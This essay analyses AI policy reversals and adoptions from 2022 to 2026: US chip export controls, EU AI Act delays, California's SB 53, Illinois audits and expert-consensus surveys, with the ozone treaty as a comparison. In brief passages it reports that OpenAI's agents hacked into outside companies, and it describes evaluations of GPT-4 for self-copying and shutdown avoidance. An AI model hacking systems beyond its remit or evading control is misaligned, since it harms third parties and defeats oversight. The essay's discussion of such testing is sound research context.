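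Company pressure may have caused the delay, and the order of events is consistent with that, but there are at least two other plausible causes. The technical standards for complying with the high-risk rules were late, which gave even a government that fully supported the rules a reason to wait. The Trump administration had also lobbied against the Act and threatened tariffs over European technology rules in general. Kraus adds that concern about Europe falling behind was widespread by early 2025, when the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the Act.

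American pressure is the weakest of these explanations. Legislators responding to it would probably have relaxed the duties on general-purpose models, since most of the companies with those duties are American. Instead, they gave more time to hospitals, banks, employers and manufacturers, many of them European, that use or sell high-risk systems. Legislators seem to have responded to their own industries, which is roughly what one would expect from Wilson's grid if European companies have more political weight in Brussels than American ones.

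### Which reversals fit

| Reversal | What changed shortly before | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Biden's order revoked** (January 2025) | The president's party | Election |
| **Diffusion Rule dropped** (May 2025) | The president, then large chip deals in the Gulf | Election and industry interests together |
| **H20 sales allowed** (July 2025) | Nvidia's losses; talks over rare earths | Industry interests or trade bargaining |
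| **Affiliates rule suspended** (November 2025) | China's controls on rare earths | Trade bargaining |
| **H200 sales allowed** (January 2026) | Nvidia's lobbying; a trade truce | Industry interests |
| **EU high-risk rules postponed** (July 2026) | Appeals from European companies; late standards | Cost and industry interests |

The H200 decision and the EU's delay fit the interest-based account best. The Diffusion Rule's withdrawal also fits, though it came only after a new president took office. The revocation of Biden's order doesn't fit, because Trump promised it before the industry had visibly shifted. The affiliates rule fits only if the account counts foreign retaliation as a cost, and a definition that broad could end up explaining every concession a government makes.

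A change in expert opinion doesn't seem to have caused any of the six reversals. The interest-based account predicted this, but it would also be expected if elections and trade talks decide most reversals, so it does little to separate those explanations. It is stronger evidence against a version of the ideas-based account in which expert agreement protects a policy once a government has adopted it. The H20 restriction lasted three months, although security specialists in both parties wanted to keep it.

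All five American reversals undid measures that the executive branch had taken by itself. Commerce can both impose and drop chip restrictions without a vote in Congress. It suspended the affiliates rule 11 days after the truce, while the EU needed eight months and the agreement of its Parliament and member states to postpone part of a law. The chip bills in the defense package would write some of the American controls into law, so that removing them would require a vote in Congress. That may be why Nvidia fought harder against a law that mostly repeated Trump's policy than its cost alone would suggest.

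## What the rival camps agreed on and how much was adopted

Expert agreement didn't keep the H20 restriction in place, but agreement may matter more earlier, when a government is deciding what to adopt. Testing this requires a record of which camps backed each measure before the decision.

Evidence of what the rival camps agreed on comes from joint texts, expert surveys and open letters. A joint text is the best evidence that two camps want the same thing, but it covers only the few people who wrote it. A survey can measure support for each policy, but the results depend heavily on whom the researchers invited and what they asked. An open letter can gather thousands of signatures on one sentence, but it may not show whether the signers ever disagreed.

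### A joint text from two opposed teams

In April 2025, two teams published widely read and nearly opposite forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027* with others, expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. At a workshop that July, people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the others edited until it represented their views.

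They published it in November 2025 as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. On policy, both teams endorsed:

- research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), plus controls that work even if alignment fails
- keeping current AI systems from running critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, on their own
- a requirement that frontier developers disclose their safety measures
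- regular safety evaluations by independent auditors, during training and at the end of it
- stronger whistleblower protections, and legal safe harbors for independent researchers
- more government expertise to track AI and evaluate models
- wider use of AI in the economy
- a watch for secret, rapid self-improvement by AI systems, with safety incidents and test results reaching the public quickly

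The teams still disagree sharply about the future. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They also think other controls can help manage AI even where alignment falls short, while the *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

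This is cross-camp consensus in the strict sense, but among five people who weren't elected to represent their camps. The text also leaves out licensing, compute caps and export controls. It appeared more than a month after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's transparency law, so it can't have influenced that law, although its authors may have held the same views earlier.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND looked for agreement on goals instead of measures. They argue that humanity will benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers stay stable enough to make that possible. A Fudan University summary with the same title (Yuan, 2026) highlights the claim that the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination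 is foreclosed." Both governments could accept that and still disagree about every law and treaty. The paper proposes common ground but doesn't show that the camps have accepted any, so it contains no agreed measures to compare with those adopted.

### What the surveys asked, and whom

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Fifty-one of them answered between April 26 and May 8, 2023. On average, 85 percent of respondents agreed with each statement.

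A year later, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) approached 303 experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, and 76 responded. They asked the experts how far each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination. The ranges below run from the risk with the lowest agreement to the risk with the highest.

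| Measure | Schuett and colleagues: developers should do this | Uuk and colleagues: this would reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment before release** | 98% | 70–86% |
| **Outside audit of the model before release** | 98% | 62–87% |
| **Reporting safety incidents** | 96% | 70–91% |
| **Stopping when a model proves too dangerous** | 92% | 51–78% |
| **Registering large training runs with a government** | 78% | Not among the eight priority measures |
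| **Notifying a government before release** | 73% | Not asked |

In the 2023 survey, 25 of the respondents worked at the companies in question, and on average they agreed with the statements more than the academics did. The results therefore don't just reflect outsiders' views of what companies should do. Non-response can't explain the majority support for audits either, because 50 of the 92 invited experts were in favor, which would be a majority even if all 41 people who didn't answer had been against them.

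But the researchers picked people with a record of work on AI safety and governance, and didn't ask how soon they expected dangerous AI or how dangerous they thought it would be. The 98 percent figure may therefore show near-unanimity within one camp. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. Two people could both support a "third-party model audit" while one pictured government inspectors and the other a consultant the company had chosen. Support was weaker for telling a government about a model before release. On a scale from −2 to 2, company employees averaged about 0.5 and academics about 1.5, though with groups this small the difference wasn't statistically significant.

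Only about six respondents in Uuk and colleagues' survey came from industry, less than half the share they had aimed for. They also asked everyone to imagine each measure as a legal duty that companies carried out properly under a capable regulator. This is a sensible way to find out whether a measure would work, but it leaves out most of what matters in the interest-based account, since respondents didn't have to consider whether companies would fight the measure or who would pay for it.

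Newer surveys provide little evidence about specific measures. In the largest, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 international experts judged the risks and who is vulnerable or responsible, but did not rate mitigations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) does compare safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. In its sample, 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with high agreement in all three groups, but this concern does not imply support for a particular law.

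*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) has a more useful design because it can show where agreement stops. Its first round, in mid-2024, was meant to identify the issues on which 29 European experts disagreed most, and the study then graded the level of consensus on each item. The survey was small, included few people from industry, and covered only Europe.

### Long lists of signatures

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence statement on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter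 65*.

The signers' politics were unusually mixed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, lists Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. However, people from opposite parties can belong to the same camp on AI. Bannon and Rice disagree on most political issues, but both were worried enough about superintelligence to sign, while someone who thinks it is fifty years away or impossible had little reason to.

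The signers may also have wanted different laws. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but only a call for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry thought there was no need to build superintelligence.

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that AI company employees published on July 28, 2026, is better evidence of agreement among people who build AI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. The tools would be for slowing development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,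 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a count of 546 signers at Anthropic (about 10 percent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 at Google (about 2 percent). The percentages use employee numbers from LinkedIn. Almost half the signers came from Anthropic, the company that talks most about AI risk. But many signers were very senior, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

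The signers' reasons varied a good deal. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had criticized informal licensing in June, was by then at OpenAI. He signed because he wanted a plan in case slowing down became necessary, and said he didn't know whether it would. His colleague Leo Gao described a "deadly race" that people had to slow to survive. The two men differed about the danger but backed the same request. The letter has no signers from outside the frontier companies, such as an economist who doubts that automated research will speed up progress much.

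Recent events had also brought the signers together. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agreement didn't cover everything. Willison notes that Anthropic hadn't signed a letter supporting open-weight models that was published shortly before.

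### Matching agreement to outcomes

The table compares the evidence of agreement on each measure with what governments did about it.

| Measure | Evidence of agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Published safety plans** | Both teams in the joint text want disclosure required | Binding in California; enacted in New York and Illinois, not yet in force |
| **Incident reports** | 96% in 2023; 70–91% in 2024 | Binding in California and the EU; enacted in New York and Illinois, not yet in force |
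| **Outside audits of models before release** | 98% in 2023; 62–87% in 2024; joint text | No US law requires them |
| **Outside audits of a company's compliance** | 86.5% in 2023 for the similar idea of governance audits | Enacted in Illinois, starting in 2028 |
| **Tests for dangerous capabilities** | 98% in 2023 | EU requires developers to test; US government testing is voluntary |
| **Limits on automated AI research** | Employees' letter asks for tools, not limits | No binding limit in the US or EU |
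| **Chip export controls** | Missing from the joint text and both surveys | Binding in the US since 2022 |

Disclosure and incident reporting are the best support for the view that consensus predicts adoption. Three states passed both. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois did so on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. It gives Illinois's deadline for reporting an incident as 72 hours, the same as New York's, whereas KPMG's summary gave it as 15 days, the same as California's.

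The word "audit" covers two different measures. The experts in both surveys endorsed an outside check on whether a model is safe to release. Illinois will instead require a yearly check on whether a company has followed its own published safety framework. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and recommend improvements, but no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. A developer with an undemanding framework could get a good audit even if no one outside the company had tested its latest model. The outside safety check that experts preferred is therefore still voluntary in the United States.

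Audits also show that expert opinion explains little about timing. Expert support for them was already very high in 2023, yet legislators in California and New York took outside evaluations out of their bills in 2025, while Illinois kept its version in 2026. The companies' position may better explain the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill as it went through the legislature, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that companies would have to make highly subjective safety judgments without clear national standards. The joint text had also appeared by the time Illinois acted, so it could also have had some influence.

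Popularity among experts didn't predict which policies Washington adopted first either. Registering training runs was one of the less popular ideas in the 2023 survey. Almost six months after the survey closed, Biden's executive order required developers to report their largest runs, while outside audits remained voluntary. Trump later revoked the order, which ended the duty to report.

Governments have not adopted limits on automated AI research, but such limits did not clearly have wide support. The employees' letter asked only for preparation, and there is little sign that experts agree on anything stronger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the same month as the letter, describes efforts toward an international agreement as at a very early stage. It predicts that surveying American and Chinese experts about AI's risks and how to address them would produce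 contradictory answers and no clear majority.

On September 3, the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws asked developers to voluntarily negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with outside verification. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that progress in AI was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". They had just passed three of the strongest AI safety laws in the country, but they didn't claim that these laws were enough, and they still wanted governments to act.

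### Export controls as the test

The US government restricted chip exports although the camps disagreed about this kind of policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argued against nonproliferation as a general approach to AI and counted export controls and licensing as nonproliferation tools. On the more worried side, Dan Hendrycks's *Superintelligence Strategy* and Anthropic both favored tighter control of chips. The two surveys don't measure how widespread the disagreement was, because they asked about steps developers could take, and only a government can impose export controls. The first chip rule, in October 2022, predates every text and survey discussed here.

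So a forecaster who ranked measures by consensus would have put chip controls near the bottom and been badly wrong. This is much less of a problem for the ideas-based account, in which governments can act without the camps' agreement.

The camps were divided over both export controls and licensing, but Congress never passed licensing, so consensus can't explain why the two policies fared differently. The likelier reason is that the Commerce Department already had power over exports.

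### Why agreement can look more powerful than it is

Rival camps agree most easily on cheap, mild measures, which are also the easiest for governments to adopt. Agreement and adoption can therefore be correlated even if agreement has no effect on adoption.

Suppose governments consider only cost when choosing among 20 proposals, 10 cheap and 10 expensive. They adopt half of the cheap proposals, whether or not the camps agree on them, and none of the expensive ones. If the camps agree on 8 of the cheap proposals and 2 of the expensive ones, governments adopt 4 of the 8 cheap agreed proposals and 1 of the 2 cheap contested ones. Overall, they adopt 4 of the 10 agreed proposals and 1 of the 10 contested ones. In this example, governments adopt agreed proposals four times as often only because more of them are cheap.

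Joint drafting makes the bias worse, because people who edit a statement until everyone accepts it tend to drop whatever somebody can't accept. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) recommends looking for this kind of common ground. Its example is better infrastructure for measuring AI, which few people would oppose and which restricts nobody.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" is a similar case. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that it played down the danger. He wrote that its phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to models that hack other companies today or to machines that replace humanity. Zvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was the right choice, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures. If so, the number of signatures partly reflects how little the letter demands.

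One remedy is to compare measures that cost about the same. Of the expensive measures in the 2023 survey, pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities had the most support, at 92 percent. No US law requires that. The closest attempt was SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Strong agreement didn't overcome the cost in this case, though the 92 percent may overstate the agreement. Each respondent could decide what "sufficiently dangerous" meant, while the people drafting a law have to define it.

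## The case that shared ideas had their own effect

Comparing measures of similar cost can show whether agreement helped at the final decision, but not whether an idea had already influenced which measures were proposed and how much they would cost. The strongest version of the ideas-based account concerns this earlier stage.

An idea can affect policy by giving officials an option they would not otherwise have had, or by supplying the wording of a law. People who hold the idea can also bring it with them when they take government jobs. And if experts who usually disagree have all backed a measure, supporting it is less risky for a politician.

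### The people behind the chip controls

In November 2018, the Commerce Department asked the public which emerging technologies it should control under a new export law. The candidates it listed included neural networks and computer vision, so officials were considering controls on AI software. In January 2020, they restricted AI software for the first time, but only a narrow kind for analyzing geospatial images. The much larger controls of October 2022 applied to chips and the machines that make them.

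Between those dates, researchers had argued that hardware was the better target. Many of them worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Jason Matheny founded in 2019. Anyone could copy software, but only a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, could make the most advanced chips or the equipment to produce them. In 2020, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET proposed denying China the equipment so that it would stay dependent on imported chips. That September, Matheny urged Congress to seek joint equipment controls with allies. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, which advised the government to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics.

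Some of these researchers then joined the government. Khan went to the National Security Council in April 2021, and Matheny held senior White House posts on technology and security in 2021 and 2022. Alan Estevez took charge of export controls at Commerce in the spring of 2022. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* reports that he soon began hearing from White House officials, including Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, who spoke with him over breakfast.

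Estevez says the White House wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce, which also promotes economic growth, wanted a more tailored rule. Several former officials told WIRED for *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble* that Chhabra's bureaucratic skill and determination were central to making the strategy happen. These accounts are good evidence that ideas had their own effect, because the same administration could have issued a much smaller rule under the same statute. Ben Buchanan, who went from CSET to advising the White House on AI, makes a broader claim. According to the summary of his ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, technical understanding moved policy on chips and AI, rather than passion or lobbying, though former officials have an obvious reason to prefer that explanation.

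The government would probably have restricted chips in some form without these researchers. A passage from the WIRED article carried by Ground News describes the policy as a gamble that "relied on ideas established in Washington decades ago", since officials had long used technology restrictions to slow China's military. Rhodium Group's *Running Target* describes a debate over which technologies to control and where to set the thresholds, and Congress was already pressing Commerce to do more. The final policy also went beyond the commission's advice. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) calls Jake Sullivan an architect of the controls. He said in September 2022 that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough. The researchers probably had more effect on what the government restricted, and how soon, than on whether it restricted anything.

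The chip controls are weaker evidence that agreement among rival camps mattered. Their supporters had different motives. Matheny had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, while many members of Congress mainly feared Chinese weapons. Both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). But the camps that dispute how dangerous AI is were divided over this kind of policy, so a coalition of China hawks and people worried about AI doesn't show that those camps agreed.

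Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic (ChinaTalk, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*), which favors tight chip controls. He took that job after leaving the government, so it can't explain what he did in 2022. But when people often move between government and companies, it is hard to separate their ideas from their employers' interests.

### California's expert report and SB 53

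On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise him. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June, without taking a position on any bill.

Until then, Senator Wiener's SB 53 had mostly dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added provisions on safety frameworks and incident reports, and said he was following the group's recommendations. The table compares the report with the law Newsom signed.

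| Subject | What the report recommended | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|---|
| **Public information** | Disclosure of safety and security practices, testing before release, sources of training data and effects after release | Large developers publish a safety framework and a summary of each new model's risk assessment; nothing on training data |
| **Incidents** | Required reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Developers must report to the state's emergency office; members of the public may |
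| **Whistleblowers** | Consider protecting good-faith warnings even where no law was broken, and consider covering contractors | Protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents; contractors not covered |
| **Outside checks** | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers who test models | No duty to hire evaluators and no new protection for researchers |
| **Thresholds** | Caution about relying on company size; regular updates | Computing power, plus revenue for the heaviest duties; a state agency recommends updates every year |

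The match is close enough to show that legislators used the report. Showing that the report changed what they did is harder, because SB 1047 already included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The clause most likely to have come from the report is the one that lets the public report incidents, which SB 1047 lacked.

The differences between the report and the law fit the interest-based account. SB 53 left out or narrowed the recommendations that would have given outsiders, or more insiders, the power to challenge a company's claims about its models. It also left out a rule on training data, but that was because California had passed a separate law on the subject in 2024.

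The report may have influenced Newsom's decision to sign more than it influenced the bill's text. He had asked for rules based on evidence, and experts he had chosen, including a prominent critic of SB 1047, then recommended something close to what Wiener proposed. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office said that the law built on their report. A governor in that position can answer critics on both sides by citing the experts. But SB 53 also cost developers much less than SB 1047 would have, and nobody can know whether he would have signed it without the report. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act without commissioning a similar study, but she had California's law to copy, so the report may have helped her indirectly.

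### Tests that moved from research into government

Before 2023, no government agency had an established way to find out whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon or copy itself to another computer. Researchers had begun to build tests for these abilities. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, tested early versions of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Its staff gave the model tools and checked whether it could acquire money and computing power or avoid being shut down. They found it ineffective at copying itself on its own.

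In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits, with Christiano and Jade Leung among them, published a paper on testing AI models for severe risks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposed that developers test what a model can do and how readily it would do harm, and use the results to decide whether to train or release it. In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety at the US institute, and Leung became chief technology officer of the British one. That November, the two institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards.

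The interest-based account explains why companies accepted the testing agreements, which required little of them, but not why officials had a usable test to offer. A government can sign a testing agreement in an afternoon, but designing the tests takes much longer. Because researchers had already started designing them, Britain could set up a working institute within months of becoming interested.

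A skeptic would answer that security agencies could have developed tests for cyberattacks and weapons by themselves, and that the tests that lasted are the ones those agencies wanted. For example, the work on cyber, biological and chemical risks continued when the US institute became CAISI. But people also supported this work for different reasons. Someone who fears AI will escape human control and someone who fears a foreign hacker can both want to know how well a model breaks into computers.

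### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Legal scholars developed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to explain how courts and legislatures function when their members disagree about basic principles. Such an agreement is useful when people can't resolve their underlying dispute soon but have to settle a practical question now. The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments supported without agreeing on where rights come from.

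The 2021 argument for such agreements in AI policy concerned a split between people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about much more capable future systems. Both groups could support rules on military AI or limits on publishing research that others might misuse. The first group might want to protect people from surveillance or fraud today, and the second might want to establish careful habits before the technology becomes more dangerous. If they argued in public instead, officials might treat them as two more interest groups and ignore both.

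Some historical evidence suggests that shared ideas can influence policy. In the 1970s, biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on standards for genetic engineering and helped start a serious public debate about the technology. Scientists who opposed missile defenses kept to concrete goals, built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defenses. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarreled bitterly in public in 2003 and may have lost influence because of it. However, advocates of cooperation chose these three cases, and a fair test would also need to include cases where governments ignored united groups.

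The argument's supporters acknowledge several weaknesses. Camps that work together may split as soon as a new question exposes the disagreement they had set aside. Acting early may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The most serious weakness is that the camps may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible development", which no legislature can enact. Agreement is most likely to affect a law when it covers specific clauses, which are also what the camps find hardest to agree on.

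### An experiment on state legislators

Most evidence about ideas comes from individual cases, where nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment that avoids this problem for one early step, getting a legislator's attention. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, according to the full study, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*.

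The researchers randomly varied the emails. Some offices received a story about AI's effects on people, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as either an ethical question or a technological competition. They recorded who clicked on links to further material and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

Emails with expert information increased engagement with the material by about 28 percent compared with the control emails, and emails with stories increased it by about 34 percent. The difference between the two was too small to show that either worked better. These increases are relative, so if 10 out of every 1,000 offices had clicked on the control email, about 13 would have clicked on either of the others.

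So information from outside can get legislators to look at a technical issue, even when the sender offers no money or votes. But the experiment measured clicks, not votes. It also didn't vary whether experts agreed with one another, so it can't show that consensus persuades anyone. If a good story works as well as expertise, then one determined camp might do as well as several that agree. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) noted that theories of lobbying assume information changes legislators' support, but that there was little direct evidence that it does.

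Agreement between experts from rival camps may also protect politicians for only a short time, because that protection weakens once the parties take sides on an issue. Early AI policymaking in the states appeared bipartisan, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines whether that will last, using a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states and case studies of enacted laws.

### The ozone treaty as a precedent

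Scholars have argued over the same problem about the ozone layer for more than thirty years, with far better data than anyone has on AI. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC production by the end of the century.

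In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) concludes from official documents and more than 35 interviews that an "epistemic community" affected when governments acted on CFCs and how strict the rules were. He uses the term for a network of specialists who share beliefs about causes and pursue common policy goals. In his account, its members had this effect mainly by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer. In his *Introduction* to the same journal issue, Haas (1992) asks how decision makers work out their country's interests when a problem is technically unfamiliar. If they rely on experts for the answer, interests aren't a cause separate from ideas.

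The membership of this community weakens Haas's argument. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people he counted, who include Rowland, Molina and other scientists, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, the State Department officials responsible for the American position. A community that includes a government's negotiators will influence that government almost by definition. The same caution applies to Khan and Matheny in the chip case.

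Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta offered a rival explanation in 1994. They scored each country on how vulnerable it was to environmental damage and how much it would cost to cut pollution, and predicted its negotiating position from those two scores.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of cuts** | Bystander | Pusher (wants strict rules) |
| **High cost of cuts** | Dragger (resists them) | Intermediate |

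*National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) reports that countries largely behaved as predicted on ozone, but that the method explained only the pushers well on acid rain. Ian Rowlands later applied the method to climate policy and found that 11 of 24 countries acted as predicted. Even on ozone there were two exceptions. West Germany scored as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, but both supported large cuts by the end of the talks. The American exception matters because Haas thinks the experts had their greatest effect in the United States.

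Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also accept that vulnerability alone may not make a government act, and that officials respond to a "scientifically informed perception" of the risk. For example, West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when people learned how badly it was damaging their own forests. This partly supports Haas's argument, because if experts can change a country's vulnerability score, the interest-based prediction already includes some of their influence.

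Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont supported an international agreement on CFCs largely because it expected to profit. CFCs had been a poor business for DuPont since the 1970s, and it expected their replacements to sell for five to ten times as much. But customers wouldn't pay that while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them.

DuPont had known about possible replacements for years, though. It identified the leading one in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. In June 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole, two of its staff began reviewing the science and concluded that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. DuPont publicly supported international limits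 that September. Commercial interest alone can't explain the timing, because the prospect of higher prices existed before DuPont changed its position. The new science and the threat of strict American rules explain the timing better, and the expected profits help explain why DuPont didn't fight the limits.

Events after 1987 favor the interest-based account, because companies' investments can explain why governments reached different positions and shared science can't. By then the main producers had access to the same science, but they had chosen different replacements for CFCs. DuPont and the French company Atochem expanded production of HCFCs, which still damage ozone a little, while Britain's ICI moved more decisively to chemicals that don't. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) shows that governments' positions followed their companies' choices. The United States had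 led the campaign against CFCs, but by the early 1990s the Europeans, except France, were the ones pushing for an early end to some of the replacements.

The same pattern appears within the Montreal Protocol itself. Governments also agreed to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries, but the United States won exemptions for its growers, who had no cheap replacement.

*Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann 2002) compares ozone policy with climate policy. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists hadn't yet agreed on what caused the ozone hole. Climate scientists built a careful consensus through an international panel, but the United States still withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. Expert agreement was therefore not necessary for the Montreal Protocol, and it wasn't enough to make Kyoto work. Grundmann gives more credit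 to the press and to a few outspoken scientists such as Rowland, who made political demands early and gained credibility as the evidence grew. The *New York Times* ran eight articles in the weeks before the Montreal signing, while the German press ran two.

Replacing fossil fuels costs much more than replacing CFCs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consensus. Grundmann replies that a larger industry also creates more business opportunities, but that seems too optimistic about how the losers would react. In *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (Grundmann, 1998), he had already rejected both DuPont's profits and expert consensus as complete explanations. He argued that one of two competing policy networks won by taking allies from the other.

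If he is right, the ozone treaty is evidence that ideas matter, but not that agreement makes them matter. He thinks the climate panel's search for consensus even hurt the case for action, because its members kept to what everyone could accept and left the public argument to the skeptics. AI researchers who soften a joint letter to get more signatures take a similar risk.

### Content and interests

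Supporters of the interest-based account can accept nearly all of this. They would say that researchers suggest measures and write clauses, but companies, voters and security agencies decide which ones pass. SB 53 fits this view, since legislators did not require the independent evaluation that the experts had recommended.

The strongest argument that shared ideas had their own effect is that a measure needs some content before anyone can support or oppose it, and the content determines whom it burdens. Controls on AI software could have burdened much of the American software industry. Controls on chips burdened a few exporters, so many fewer companies had a reason to oppose them. The design of limits on CFCs mattered in the same way. DuPont could support a gradual reduction because it would have time to sell the replacements, and it wanted a slower schedule than American regulators did.

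But people often design a measure around what the powerful will accept. Wiener wrote SB 53 after watching Newsom veto a more expensive bill, so the interests it faced partly shaped its content. The chip proposals are better evidence for the ideas-based account, since researchers published them two years before the rule and some of them helped to shape it.

The accounts make different predictions about two inexpensive measures that the new Congress could consider in 2027. One is a legal safe harbor for independent researchers who test AI models. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both endorsed it, as did California's experts. It serves no established security goal and would reduce a company's power to ban or sue people who probe its products. The other is a government register of large training runs. It is missing from the two teams' joint statement, but it would help security agencies,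 and filling in a form would cost a developer very little. The largest developers tolerated a similar duty under Biden's order.

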